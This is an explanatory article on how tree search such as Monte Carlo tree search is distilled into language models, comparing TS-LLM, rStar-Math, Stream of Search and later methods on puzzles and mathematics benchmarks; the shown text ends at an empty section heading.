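# Distilling tree search into language models: AlphaZero-like decoding and Stream of Search

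## Background: tree search and how its results are trained into a model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary generation picks one continuation and moves on, while tree search tries several, estimates which are promising, and returns to the better ones before committing to any. The technique comes from game-playing programs, and researchers now use it with language models on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics problems, logic and code.

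Search adds to a model's inference-time compute, the computation it uses while answering, and this extra computation is needed again for every new question. Distillation is meant to avoid that. Here it means training a model to produce directly what previously took search or a stronger model. If it works, the model keeps some of the benefit of search without running it.

### Writing text as a sequence of choices

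A search requires states, actions and a reward. For text, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action adds something to it. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) let an action be either a single token (a word or a fragment of one) or a whole reasoning step of about a sentence. The language model acts as the policy, which chooses the next action, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces. Only the choice of action is random, because adding a given action to a given text always yields the same new text, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*.

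In the Game of 24, a player gets four whole numbers between 1 and 13 and must use each exactly once to make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. (Countdown is the general form of the puzzle, in which the target varies.) With 2, 5, 8 and 11, the step "11 − 5 = 6" leaves 2, 6 and 8. Then "8 ÷ 2 = 4" leaves 4 and 6, and "4 × 6 = 24" solves the puzzle. The opening "2 × 5 = 10" looks just as reasonable, but it leaves 8, 10 and 11, which cannot be combined to make 24.

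An action can be a single token or a whole step. The program can list every possible token, but a tree built from tokens becomes very deep. Using whole steps keeps the tree shallow, but there are too many possible sentences to list, so the program samples a limited number of candidates at each node. If "11 − 5 = 6" is not in the sample, searching further below that node will not recover it.

The reward usually comes only at the end. In the Game of 24, a player who opens with "2 × 5 = 10" gets no signal that anything is wrong until the last step misses the target. A value function provides an earlier signal, a learned estimate of how likely a partial solution is to end well. To train one, Feng and colleagues sample many complete answers, score them, and fit the estimate at each intermediate step to the final score. They also train an outcome reward model, which scores finished answers when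 the true score isn't available.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeatedly extends promising branches and passes the results back up the tree. Rémi Coulom coined the name in 2006 for a method that applied random sampling to game trees. Language-model researchers later borrowed the variant used in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

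Each node of the tree is a state *s*, and each branch from it is an action *a*. The program stores three main quantities for each branch: N(s,a), the number of times the search has taken it; Q(s,a), the average value of the states the search reached through it; and P(s,a), the probability the policy gave the action before any search.

1. Select. Starting from the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score at each node until it arrives at a leaf, a state that it has not yet opened up.
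2. Expand. It adds the actions available there as new branches, with visit counts of zero and with probabilities from the policy.
3. Evaluate. The value function gives the leaf a number. Older versions of MCTS played the game through to the end instead, which for a language model means writing out the rest of the answer.
4. Back up. The program retraces its path to the root, adds one to every visit count on the way, and folds the leaf's value into every average.

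The score in the selection step is the PUCT rule (roughly, "predictor plus upper confidence bound for trees"):

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

The first term favours actions that have led to good results so far. The second is a bonus that is larger for actions that the policy gives higher probability, and it shrinks as the search visits an action more often. The constant *c* controls how much the search explores.

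Suppose a node has two actions, eight visits so far, and c = 1. The square root of 8 is about 2.83.

| Action | Q | P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.4 × 2.83 / 7 ≈ 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 × 2.83 / 3 ≈ 0.57 | 0.77 |

The search tries the second action next, even though its average value is much lower, because the policy gives it a probability of 0.6 and it has been visited only twice. The visit counts become (6, 3). If the new leaf also has a value of 0.2, the averages don't change, the scores become about 0.67 and 0.65, and the search returns to the first action.

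When the budget of rounds runs out, the program turns the visit counts at the root into an improved policy:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / (sum of N(b)^(1/τ) over all actions b)

Here τ is a temperature. At τ = 1 the rule divides each count by the total, so (6, 3) gives (0.67, 0.33). At τ = 0.5 it squares the counts before dividing, which gives a sharper distribution, (0.8, 0.2). The policy started with (0.4, 0.6), so nine rounds of search have reversed which option is more likely, and (0.67, 0.33) can serve as a training target for the policy.

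DeepMind's engineers arrived by hand at the rule of using visit counts as a policy, and it is not obvious why this should work well. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) justified the rule by proving that the visit distribution tracks the solution of a standard optimization problem, which is to find the distribution *y* that maximizes the expected Q minus λ times the divergence between *y* and the original policy. The weight λ falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits, so the search stays close to the policy early on and relies more on its own value estimates as evidence builds up. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the exact solution as the distribution at which the selection scores of all actions are equal. In the example, after the ninth visit and with Q unchanged,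 that solution is about (0.65, 0.35), which is close to the distribution given by the visit counts.

The approximation is worse when the search runs for only a few rounds. Grill and colleagues explain that ratios of small whole numbers can express only a few distributions, that a good discovery late in the search barely changes the counts, and that an action the search never tried gets no improvement. These problems matter for language models because every expansion of a text tree requires a large model to generate text, whereas AlphaGo Zero ran its 1,600 simulations per move with a fairly small network.

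### Expert iteration

Everything so far improves one decision at a time. To carry the improvement over to other decisions, Anthony, Tian and Barber proposed expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The method alternates between a slow "expert", which is a tree search, and a fast "apprentice", which is a neural network. The search runs from many positions and produces better choices than the network would make alone, and the network is trained to match those choices. The improved network then guides the next search, making it stronger, and the loop repeats.

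The network can be trained to copy either the single move that the search chose or the full distribution of visits. Anthony and colleagues tried both on the board game Hex, and training on the visit distribution produced a player about 50 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.) In the worked example, copying the chosen move would make the target (1, 0), which discards the information that the second action was a serious candidate.

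AlphaGo Zero used the same loop, with games that the program played against itself. So did its successor AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied to chess, shogi and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. One network outputs both the move probabilities **p** and a value *v*. After each game the rules give the result *z*: in chess, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimizes

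(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

The first term trains the value estimate to match the game's result, and the second trains the move probabilities to match the visit distribution π. AlphaZero began from random play, with 800 simulations per search, and after 44 million games of chess it beat the champion program Stockfish without losing any of 100 games. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The network had learned which moves were worth searching, and this replaced much of the brute calculation that a conventional engine relies on.

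Distillation does not put all of the search's strength into the network. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search by having it play its most probable move. It rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the searching program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With search, the same network rated 5,185. After 40 days of distillation, a single pass through the network was therefore nearly as strong as the older program with search, but searching during play still added more than 2,000 points. This result may not carry over to text, since in Go the network is small and the search enormous, but it shows that search can still be needed after successful distillation.

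### Why the final score has to be reliable

In chess and Go, the rules determine who won, regardless of what the network or the search estimated. The value function may misjudge a position, but training on the results of games keeps correcting it. MCTS also tolerates some noise because it averages over many evaluations. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero paper that errors tend to cancel out in a large subtree, whereas the minimax search of conventional chess programs carries the largest error up to the root.

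Averaging helps only if the errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a learned score consistently overrates confident-sounding but wrong solutions. The search will favor those solutions because it looks for the highest score, and training on its results will make the policy more likely to write them. The next search then starts from that policy. This is why most of the work in this area uses puzzles, mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Wei and colleagues judge that tree search is most effective where such checking is available, and report that gains over plain decoding there are often 10 to 40%.

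Even an exact check can miss errors in the parts of a solution it doesn't test. A short program can verify every step of a Game of 24 solution, but the usual check for a word problem compares only the final number. A solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning may therefore go into the training set with the good ones.

### Solutions or records of the search

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three results of a finished search: the action it chose, the distribution of visits over the alternatives, and the continuations it explored. For a language model, the main choice is whether to train on the solution alone or on the exploration too.

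With the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11, the solution is the three correct lines of arithmetic, without the search that found them. A model that trains on it must learn to write "11 − 5 = 6" first, though nothing in the text shows why that is better than "2 × 5 = 10". Feng and colleagues trained their system TS-LLM this way. Their training step raises the probability of the successful texts that the search found, which is simpler than AlphaZero's target because it ignores how often the search visited the alternatives.

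The other kind of data is a search trace, which writes out the whole search as one text, including dead ends. It would open with "2 × 5 = 10", try combinations of 8, 10 and 11, note that none works, return to the original four numbers, and then try "11 − 5 = 6". Gandhi and colleagues trained models on such texts in *Stream of Search* (2024). The model learns a procedure that it can run while answering, so it doesn't have to guess right the first time. But each answer is longer because it contains its own search, so a single model now uses the inference-time compute that distillation might have saved to generate the extra tokens.

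"Learned from search" means different things for models trained on solutions and models trained on traces. Training on solutions should improve a model's performance when it answers briefly. A model trained on traces may do no better on its first attempt but still solve more problems, because it detects failures and backtracks.

### Two rivals that use no tree

Tree search should be compared with simpler ways of training a model on its own attempts. The simplest is rejection sampling, which draws many independent answers to each question and trains on the correct ones. It needs no value function or tree, and the draws can all run in parallel, but it rarely finds answers to the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, then *k* draws include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Fifty draws succeed about 92% of the time at p = 0.05 but only about 5%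 of the time at p = 0.001, so the hardest problems add almost nothing to the training set. Tree search can do better on these problems if its value function scores good partial solutions highly, because the search can then continue from them instead of starting over. If the value function is poor, tree search amounts to sampling with extra computation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts, scored by an automatic check of the answer. Commonly, the model writes a group of attempts at one question, and the checker scores each 1 or 0. The update then raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25 (some versions rescale these weights). The model also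 learns from its failures, which rejection sampling discards, and it makes new attempts after each update. But if all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

These methods can all use the same program to check answers, but they use its result differently. Wei and colleagues describe the reward within a search as a transient signal, which guides the search on one problem without changing the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the parameters and so affects every later answer. Expert iteration changes the parameters by training the model on the search results, which requires a tree search on every training problem. With the same computation, rejection sampling could draw many more answers, and reinforcement learning could run many more updates.

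## Searching with a language model and training on the solutions found

TS-LLM was an early attempt to run the whole AlphaZero loop on a language model. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy with and without search, both before and after training. Their results therefore show separately how much search improves accuracy and how much the model itself improves from training on searches.

### How TS-LLM searches

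The team first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions so that it wrote its reasoning in steps. For mathematics and logic, they used LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023. They used the much smaller GPT-2 for chess endgames and for a preference task in which a learned reward replaces human judgments of replies.

In the reasoning tasks, each node is a sentence and the trees are small, with at most 20 branches per node and four levels for the Game of 24, and six branches and eight levels for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The preference task has no natural steps, so each node is a single token, with up to 50 branches and 64 levels. In the Game of 24, raising the cap on branches from 6 to 20 to 50 increased accuracy from 41.6% to 63.3% to 74.5%, which suggests that the tree lacked a good step in many of the failures.

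The value function is a second copy of the language model, with a small extra network that outputs one number at the end of each step. Training minimizes the squared error

L = Σₜ (v(sₜ) − zₜ)²

where sₜ is the partial solution after step t and zₜ is its target. In the simplest version, the target is the final score of the answer that the step came from. Suppose "11 − 5 = 6" opens ten sampled answers and four of them reach 24. Its targets are then four ones and six zeros, and the number with the smallest squared error is their mean, 0.4. This is the model's estimated chance of success if it carries on from there.

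Earlier systems, such as Tree of Thoughts, prompted a language model to judge partial solutions instead of training a value function. Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Game of 24, using the same policy and a simple breadth-first search for both. Accuracy was 64.8% with the trained value function and 21.0% with judgments from GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model than LLaMA2-7B.

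The main search algorithm, MCTS-α, takes the current partial solution as its root and runs several rounds of MCTS with the PUCT rule, using the value function to score leaves. It then samples a branch with probabilities based on the visit counts, adds that step to the solution, and makes the result the new root. It can't go back past the root, so only restarting the whole search can undo a bad early step.

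### Gains from searching while answering

The table compares MCTS-α with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. The last column shows a baseline without tree search, which samples several complete answers and chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by the outcome reward model's scores. For chess, the baseline uses the highest-scoring sample instead of a vote. Parentheses show the average number of tokens per problem.

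| Task | Greedy | MCTS-α | Sampling with reward-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4% (98) | 51.9% (561) | 52.3% (500) |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% (76) | 63.3% (412) | 50.6% (684) |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 48.8% (92) | 99.4% (190) | 83.2% (273) |
| Chess endgames | 58.1% (37) | 96.9% (797) | 73.8% (782) |

Tree search uses between two and twenty times as many tokens as greedy decoding, so comparing the two overstates the benefit of search. Against a simple baseline with a similar token budget, its advantage on GSM8K disappears. Feng and colleagues wrote that they were surprised at how well the baseline did. Tree search still does clearly better on the other three tasks.

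Not all of that improvement is due to MCTS. A search that follows the highest-value branch at each step, without counting visits or passing values back up the tree, gets 64.8% in the Game of 24, slightly more than MCTS-α. Most of the improvement there comes from the value function. In chess endgames, where the tree can be 50 levels deep, the simpler search gets only 67.8%, compared with 96.9% for MCTS-α, so looking ahead and revising the estimates helps a lot.

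### One round of training

To train the policy, the team ran MCTS-α on the training questions, kept the successful solutions, and minimized −log π(y|x), the negative log-probability of each whole solution y given its question x. This loss doesn't use the visit counts that AlphaZero trains its policy to match, so a step that the search visited only slightly more often than the alternatives gets the same weight as one that it visited almost every time. The team also retrained the value function and the outcome reward model on all the search results, including the failures.

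After one round of training, greedy accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. Search with the old model had reached 51.9%, so the new model achieved 6.5 of the 10.5 points gained by search without searching itself. But a model trained by rejection sampling, with 100 draws per question, reached 47.5%. The difference of 0.4 points is about five of the 1,300 test problems, which is too small to show that tree search produced better training data than plain sampling and filtering on GSM8K.

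The results on the preference task are more favorable to search. Training on search solutions raised the greedy model's average reward from 0.39 to 1.87, while rejection sampling reached 1.16. PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) reached 2.53. Feng and colleagues consider the comparison with PPO not fully fair because PPO made several rounds of updates and TS-LLM made only one. They expected more rounds to close the gap, but a single round can't show whether the gains would accumulate.

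Training also improved later searches. MCTS-α's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.9% to 56.5% when it used the new policy, value function and reward model together. The trained model still gained almost nine percentage points from searching, just as AlphaGo Zero still relied on search after its network was trained.

### Learning from better and worse steps

Training only on successful solutions discards most of the tree. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used more of it by training the model to prefer the candidate step with the highest Q at each level over the one with the lowest. They used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text, compared with a reference copy of the model. Visit counts serve as a measure of confidence in each preference label.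 If the search visited the preferred step six times and the rejected step twice, the loss treats the label as having a 2/8, or 25%, chance of being the wrong way round.

They tested this on Mistral-7B and compared it with the same training loop run on pairs of whole sampled answers, using a comparable amount of computation. On GSM8K, the tree version scored 80.7% and the version without a tree 79.7%, both up from 75.9%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the tree version scored slightly lower, at 32.2% against 32.9%. The abstract reports 81.8% on GSM8K and 34.7% on MATH, but those results come from a variant that gives the search the ground-truth solutions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the tree version scored much higher (74.8% against 63.1%), but ordinary fine-tuning on the answers scored higher still, at 79.3%.

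A weak evaluator probably explains much of this. Xie and colleagues trained no value function and instead combined the correctness of final answers with the model's confidence in its own steps. Without a reference answer, the model scored a correct MATH solution above a wrong one only 48.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding ground-truth solutions to the search raised the accuracy of the training pairs from 81.2% to 97.9%.

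### Four rounds of search and training

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, put more effort into evaluation and ran the loop four times on 747,000 mathematics problems. Each step in their trees is a sentence with a piece of Python code, and the program discards any step whose code fails to run. (Code that runs can still compute the wrong thing, so this removes only some errors.)

Guan and colleagues also changed how the evaluator learns. Averages from a limited search can separate good steps from bad ones, but they are too noisy to rank two good steps. So they trained a "process preference model" only to rank the steps with the highest Q above those with the lowest, not to predict the Q values. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to their concern about noise, as it cites evidence that step labels estimated from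 sampled continuations are often worse than human labels. To train the policy, Guan and colleagues kept the two correct solutions with the highest average Q for each problem, and they started from the original base model in every round of fine-tuning.

| Round | Model that ran the search | Training problems solved | MATH after training, no search | MATH after training, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
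| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (236B) | 60.2% | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 7B model from round 1 | 66.6% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 7B model from round 2 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 7B model from round 3 | 90.3% | 78.4% | 89.4% |

Guan and colleagues describe their method as working without distillation from superior models, but a model more than thirty times larger produced the data for round 1. That round raised the MATH score of the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 58.8% to 69.6% when answering without search. Three more rounds, which used data from the small model's own searches, raised it to 78.4%, so round 1 accounts for 10.8 of the 19.6 points gained. The final score is higher than the large model's 75.3% on MATH, but the small model still scored lower on GSM8K (89.7% against 94.9%).

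The evaluator contributed most of the improvement with search. With the round-1 policy unchanged, switching to the round-4 preference model raised accuracy on MATH from 75.2% to 87.0%. Switching to the round-4 policy as well added only 2.4 points.

rStar-Math also has the strongest result for a tree over rejection sampling. The team fine-tuned the same base model on two datasets: solutions from the round-4 search, and correct solutions chosen by an outcome reward model from 32 independent samples per problem. Search data gave 78.4% on MATH and rejection sampling 73.4%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, the scores were 26.7% and 13.3%, or eight problems against four. The budgets were not equal, however. In round 4, problems that remained unsolved after 16 rollouts got another 64, and then up to 128 if necessary, so some of the five points on MATH may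 come from extra computation and the harder problems it brought into the training set.

The loop takes a lot of compute. Round 1 ran on 80 H100 processors for about two weeks, rounds 2 and 3 each ran on 60 smaller A100s for three days, and round 4 took a week. The team stopped after round 4 because they checked 20 of the unsolved problems by hand and found that 19 had wrong reference answers. Search still takes a lot of compute when the finished system answers questions, with one search trajectory using about 5,500 tokens on MATH and 15,700 on AIME.

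### Search inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't require tree search, but its gains shrink after long training. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tried to counter this with MCTS. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and used search only on problems it solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts.

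DeepSearch weights each step in an attempt by that step's own value in the tree, whereas ordinary group-based training gives every token in an attempt the same weight. If the search finds no correct solution, the program passes back the score of the wrong attempt in which the model was most confident. It chooses where to search next by comparing all the open leaves at once instead of descending from the root. It also stores correct solutions so that it doesn't have to search for them again.

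DeepSearch raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 61.70% to 62.95% in 50 more training steps, which took 330 GPU hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.78% after 326 hours and only 62.02% after 1,883. Search therefore added a little under one point beyond what longer training achieved, though each step with search took more than six times as much GPU time as an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues also claim a 72-fold gain in efficiency, but this compares their 330 hours with the 24,000 used to produce their starting model, and DeepSearch needed those hours as well.

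A plain version of MCTS lowered the model's average to 60.27%. The gain appeared only after the team changed how scores pass up the tree, how each step is weighted, and how the search picks its next node. The choice of failures also mattered, since using a random wrong attempt instead of the most confident one left the full system at 62.09%, about the same as ordinary training.

### Larger searches that give worse answers

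DeepSeek's engineers also had trouble with MCTS when they developed DeepSeek-R1, the model that popularized reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's report highlights how hard it is to keep improving a model through its own tree searches.

One possible reason is that a bigger search doesn't always find better solutions. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) repeated TS-LLM's setup with larger budgets. On GSM8K, AlphaZero-style search averaged 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens but 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. Drawing 32 answers and keeping the one with the highest value did about as well as the larger search, scoring 53.4% with 3,500 tokens. In the Game of 24, search fell less, from 84.3% to 82.9%, and stayed far above the 54.1% scored by drawing 32 answers.

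In the trees that led to wrong answers, the search had put most of its visits into a few branches. Because the final choice favors the most visited branch, a larger search budget can entrench an early mistake.

Their fix, ReSCALE, replaces PUCT at the root with a knockout procedure called Sequential Halving. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation, the best four get two more each, and the best two get four more each. ReSCALE also adds random noise to the policy's scores when it picks the candidates. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose with the search budget, from 55.1% to 57.9% to 58.4%. In a separate test, removing the knockout lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. Ugadiarov and colleagues changed only the decoding, so it remains open whether a model would learn more from these searches.

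### Visit counts split among paraphrases

Zhang and colleagues found a different problem with the visit counts. Two branches in text may express the same idea in different words, whereas two branches from a Go position are different moves. In one of their trees, branches A and B made the same substitution and reached the same quadratic equation, while branch C used another method. The search had visited A eight times and B and C once each. Standard MCTS gave B and C equal exploration bonuses, even though it had already explored B's approach thoroughly through A. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that if every inferior strategy appears in *m* wordings, counting each wording separately makes the search lose *m* times as much reward in the long run.

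The method, LPC-MCTS, uses the model's internal representation of the text to estimate how familiar an idea is. Each time the search produces a piece of reasoning, the program flips a set of coins, records them as +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict them from that representation. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is their average. The square of that average is 1 after one visit and about 1/*n* after *n* visits, so its inverse serves as a visit count. Paraphrases tend to have similar representations, so a visit to one can raise the count of another. This effect is modest. In the search tree, 16 updates on one branch raised the counts of siblings with the same reasoning by 5.5% and lowered those of siblings with different reasoning by 3.2%.

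Zhang and colleagues tested the method on problems from five mathematics competitions, with models that could run code. Using LPC-MCTS instead of standard MCTS in both training and answering raised average accuracy by 4.96 points on Qwen2.5-7B (from 27.83% to 32.79%) and by 4.37 points on Qwen3-4B (from 62.13% to 66.50%). It added at most 20% to training time. Most of the gain came from better search while answering, since changing the counts only at that stage, with the trained model held fixed, raised accuracy by 3.79 and 2.71 points.

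The same experiments show how much a model keeps from tree search when it answers by ordinary sampling. DAPO, in the table below, is a group-based form of reinforcement learning without a tree. Zhang and colleagues also tried three versions of DAPO that encourage exploration, and the second row shows the best of the three for each model.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, no search | Qwen3-4B, no search |
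|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 21.63% | 51.96% |
| DAPO with encouragement to explore | 23.92% | 53.83% |
| Standard MCTS | 22.33% | 53.29% |
| LPC-MCTS | 24.25% | 54.00% |

Using standard MCTS during training improved on DAPO by 0.7 and 1.3 points, and using LPC-MCTS improved on it by 2.6 and 2.0 points. But training without a tree came within 0.3 and 0.2 points of LPC-MCTS when it encouraged exploration, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

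## Training on the search itself: Stream of Search and later work

TS-LLM trained its policy only on the solutions a search found, so the model never saw a mistake followed by a recovery. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) argued that models trained this way struggle to recover because one early mistake leads to others. They trained a model on search traces instead.

### Turning a tree into text

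One of their Countdown puzzles is to reach 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The table shows a clean solution next to a shortened search trace.

| Clean solution | Search trace |
|---|---|
| 74 + 24 = 98, leaving 36, 44 and 98 | Start from 74, 24, 36 and 44. Try 74 − 44 = 30, 44 − 36 = 8, 44 − 24 = 20, 74 − 24 = 50 and 74 − 36 = 38. |
| 36 + 44 = 80, leaving 98 and 80 | Move to 24, 36 and 30. Try 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12, and then four other operations. |
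| 98 − 80 = 18, the goal | Move to each of the other four sets of three numbers and try five operations on each. |
| | Return to 30 and 12. Try 30 − 12 = 18, the goal. |

The trace reaches 18 by a different route and takes 31 operations instead of three. It comes from a breadth-first search, which works through each level of the tree before going deeper, so it finds the pair 30 and 12 early but tries 24 other operations before subtracting 12 from 30.

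The text includes the current numbers, the target, each operation, each move to another state, and each check against the target. It leaves out the heuristic (a rule of thumb for ranking states), its scores, and the decisions to drop unpromising branches. In the example, the search visits the sets of three numbers in order of how close their sums are to 18. Those sums (90, 106, 106, 130 and 130) don't appear in the text, so a model has to infer why 24, 36 and 30 came first. Gandhi and colleagues left these parts out on purpose because they expected the model to form its own internal version of them, which later training could improve.

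### Traces against clean solutions

The team generated training data by running 12 search strategies on 500,000 puzzles with four numbers and targets between 10 and 100. Each strategy paired one of two heuristics with either depth-first search or breadth-first search limited to one of five widths. Only about 57% of the traces reached the target, and the team kept the failed ones in the training set.

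Stream of Search trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on the search traces, and another on clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on traces solved 51.3% of puzzles, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on clean solutions. The model trained on traces also solved 49.0% of puzzles with targets withheld from training. A trace counts as a success if a correct path to the target appears anywhere in it.

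The trace model did better even though it had seen only 285,000 successful examples, but it also used far more computation per puzzle. The clean-solution model wrote one short solution, while the trace model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and its successful traces visited about 75 states on average. The comparison shows that a model can learn to search in text, but not that this is a good use of the extra computation.

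The trace model solved slightly fewer puzzles than the search programs that produced its training data. But those programs had exact arithmetic, while the model had to calculate every result itself and made about two arithmetic errors per trace.

### Did the model discover new strategies?

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model on its own searches in two ways. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a form of expert iteration without an external tree search, the model writes traces and the team fine-tunes the original model on 100,000 correct ones. Three rounds raised accuracy from 51.3% to 55.6%. APA (advantage-induced policy alignment), a reinforcement learning algorithm, raised it from the same baseline to 56.5%, using a reward based on each trace's correctness and length. The paper's text gives the gains as about 5 and 6 points, slightly more than these accuracies imply.

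The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of puzzles that had gone unsolved in the training data. Each training trace came from only one of the 12 strategies, so another strategy could have solved some of these puzzles, and a model that had learned all 12 might have solved those by switching strategies, without discovering a new one. The models solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

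That 4% shows that the models went beyond any single strategy in their training data. The APA model's searches also overlapped less with the 12 strategies than the original model's did. But a random mixture of known strategies would also solve some puzzles that each one misses, so showing that the model had found a new method would require a comparison with such a mixture. Better arithmetic also explains part of the overall gain, since APA reduced errors from 2.2 to 0.7 per trace. Gandhi and colleagues wrote that they saw some evidence of new strategies, though in their abstract they describe the discovery only as potential.

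### Traces against parallel sampling

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained small models from scratch, some on depth-first search traces and others on clean solutions to only the puzzles that the search had solved. They then gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation per problem. The trace model used it for one long search, while the clean-solution model drew many independent answers and succeeded if any was correct.

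The clean-solution model did better than the trace model at every budget on Countdown, but worse on hard Sudoku boards, where only about 20 of the 81 cells are filled in.

Qin and colleagues give two reasons for the result on Countdown. First, the trace model copied the inefficiencies of the search it learned from, so it made many mistakes on the same puzzles where depth-first search did. The clean-solution model could find its own approach, and it needed no more than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it could solve. Second, the traces made the model spell out steps it could have worked out internally. When the team removed the last search step from each trace, the trace model performed about as well as the clean-solution model. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped less.

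The quality of the traces also limited how much a larger model could improve. The depth-first search solved only 57% of the Countdown puzzles, and increasing the trace model from 3 million to 144 million parameters brought no improvement. The Sudoku search solved about 98% of its boards, and larger trace models did improve there. Sudoku also has a much deeper tree. A clean-solution model has to fill about 60 cells without an error, whereas a Countdown solution has only three steps, so a fresh attempt takes little compute.

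Reinforcement learning then removed much of the trace model's disadvantage. After more training on the same Countdown puzzles, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles at the largest budget, compared with 57% for the search it had imitated. The puzzles it solved also overlapped less with those that depth-first search solved. This is better evidence for new strategies than the 4% in Stream of Search, although the test had only 200 puzzles and the model had learned from one strategy.

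The clean-solution model instead got better at puzzles it could already solve. After the extra training, it solved 82 of the 200 puzzles on its first attempt, all of which it could previously solve within 64 attempts. Its answers also became less varied, so sampling more of them helped much less than before.

### Keeping the branches apart

Writing a tree as one sequence takes a lot of compute because the model attends to all the earlier dead ends each time it adds a token. The compute for attention grows with the square of the trace's length. The longest traces also take up most of the model's context. Gandhi and colleagues limited their puzzles to four numbers because traces for five can run to 60,000 tokens.

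*TSLM* (tree-structured language modeling; Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) keeps the failed branches in the training data but separates them from one another. At each state, the model lists several possible next steps and marks each as open, failed or successful. A program then copies every open branch into its own sequence, and the model continues these in parallel. If such a model were working on 24, 36 and 30 in the earlier puzzle, its context would contain the step "74 − 44 = 30" and the operations it had already tried on those three numbers, but not its work on 74, 24 and 8.

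The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on fewer than 10,000 examples per task, using clean solutions, whole search traces in one sequence, or TSLM's separate branches. In Gridworld, the model must find a path across a grid described in words.

| Task | Clean solutions | Trace in one sequence | TSLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Gridworld, up to 10 × 10 | 78.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
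| Gridworld, up to 20 × 20 | 33.0% | 81.1% | 91.5% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 55.9% | 61.6% |

The team trained the models only on the smaller grids, so TSLM also did better on problems harder than those in its training data. It stopped without an answer on 97 of 100 unsolvable Game of 24 puzzles, while the other models almost always made one up.

These scores count TSLM's whole search as a single attempt, so the comparison with clean solutions again favors search. The comparison with one-sequence traces is more informative because both models search. TSLM was also faster on GSM8K. Word problems have no ready-made tree, so the team had to build training trees from sampled steps and reference solutions. On these problems, reinforcement learning without a tree reached 60.8%, nearly matching TSLM. TSLM is also less simple than Stream of Search because it needs a program outside the model to manage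 the branches.

### Chess and competition mathematics

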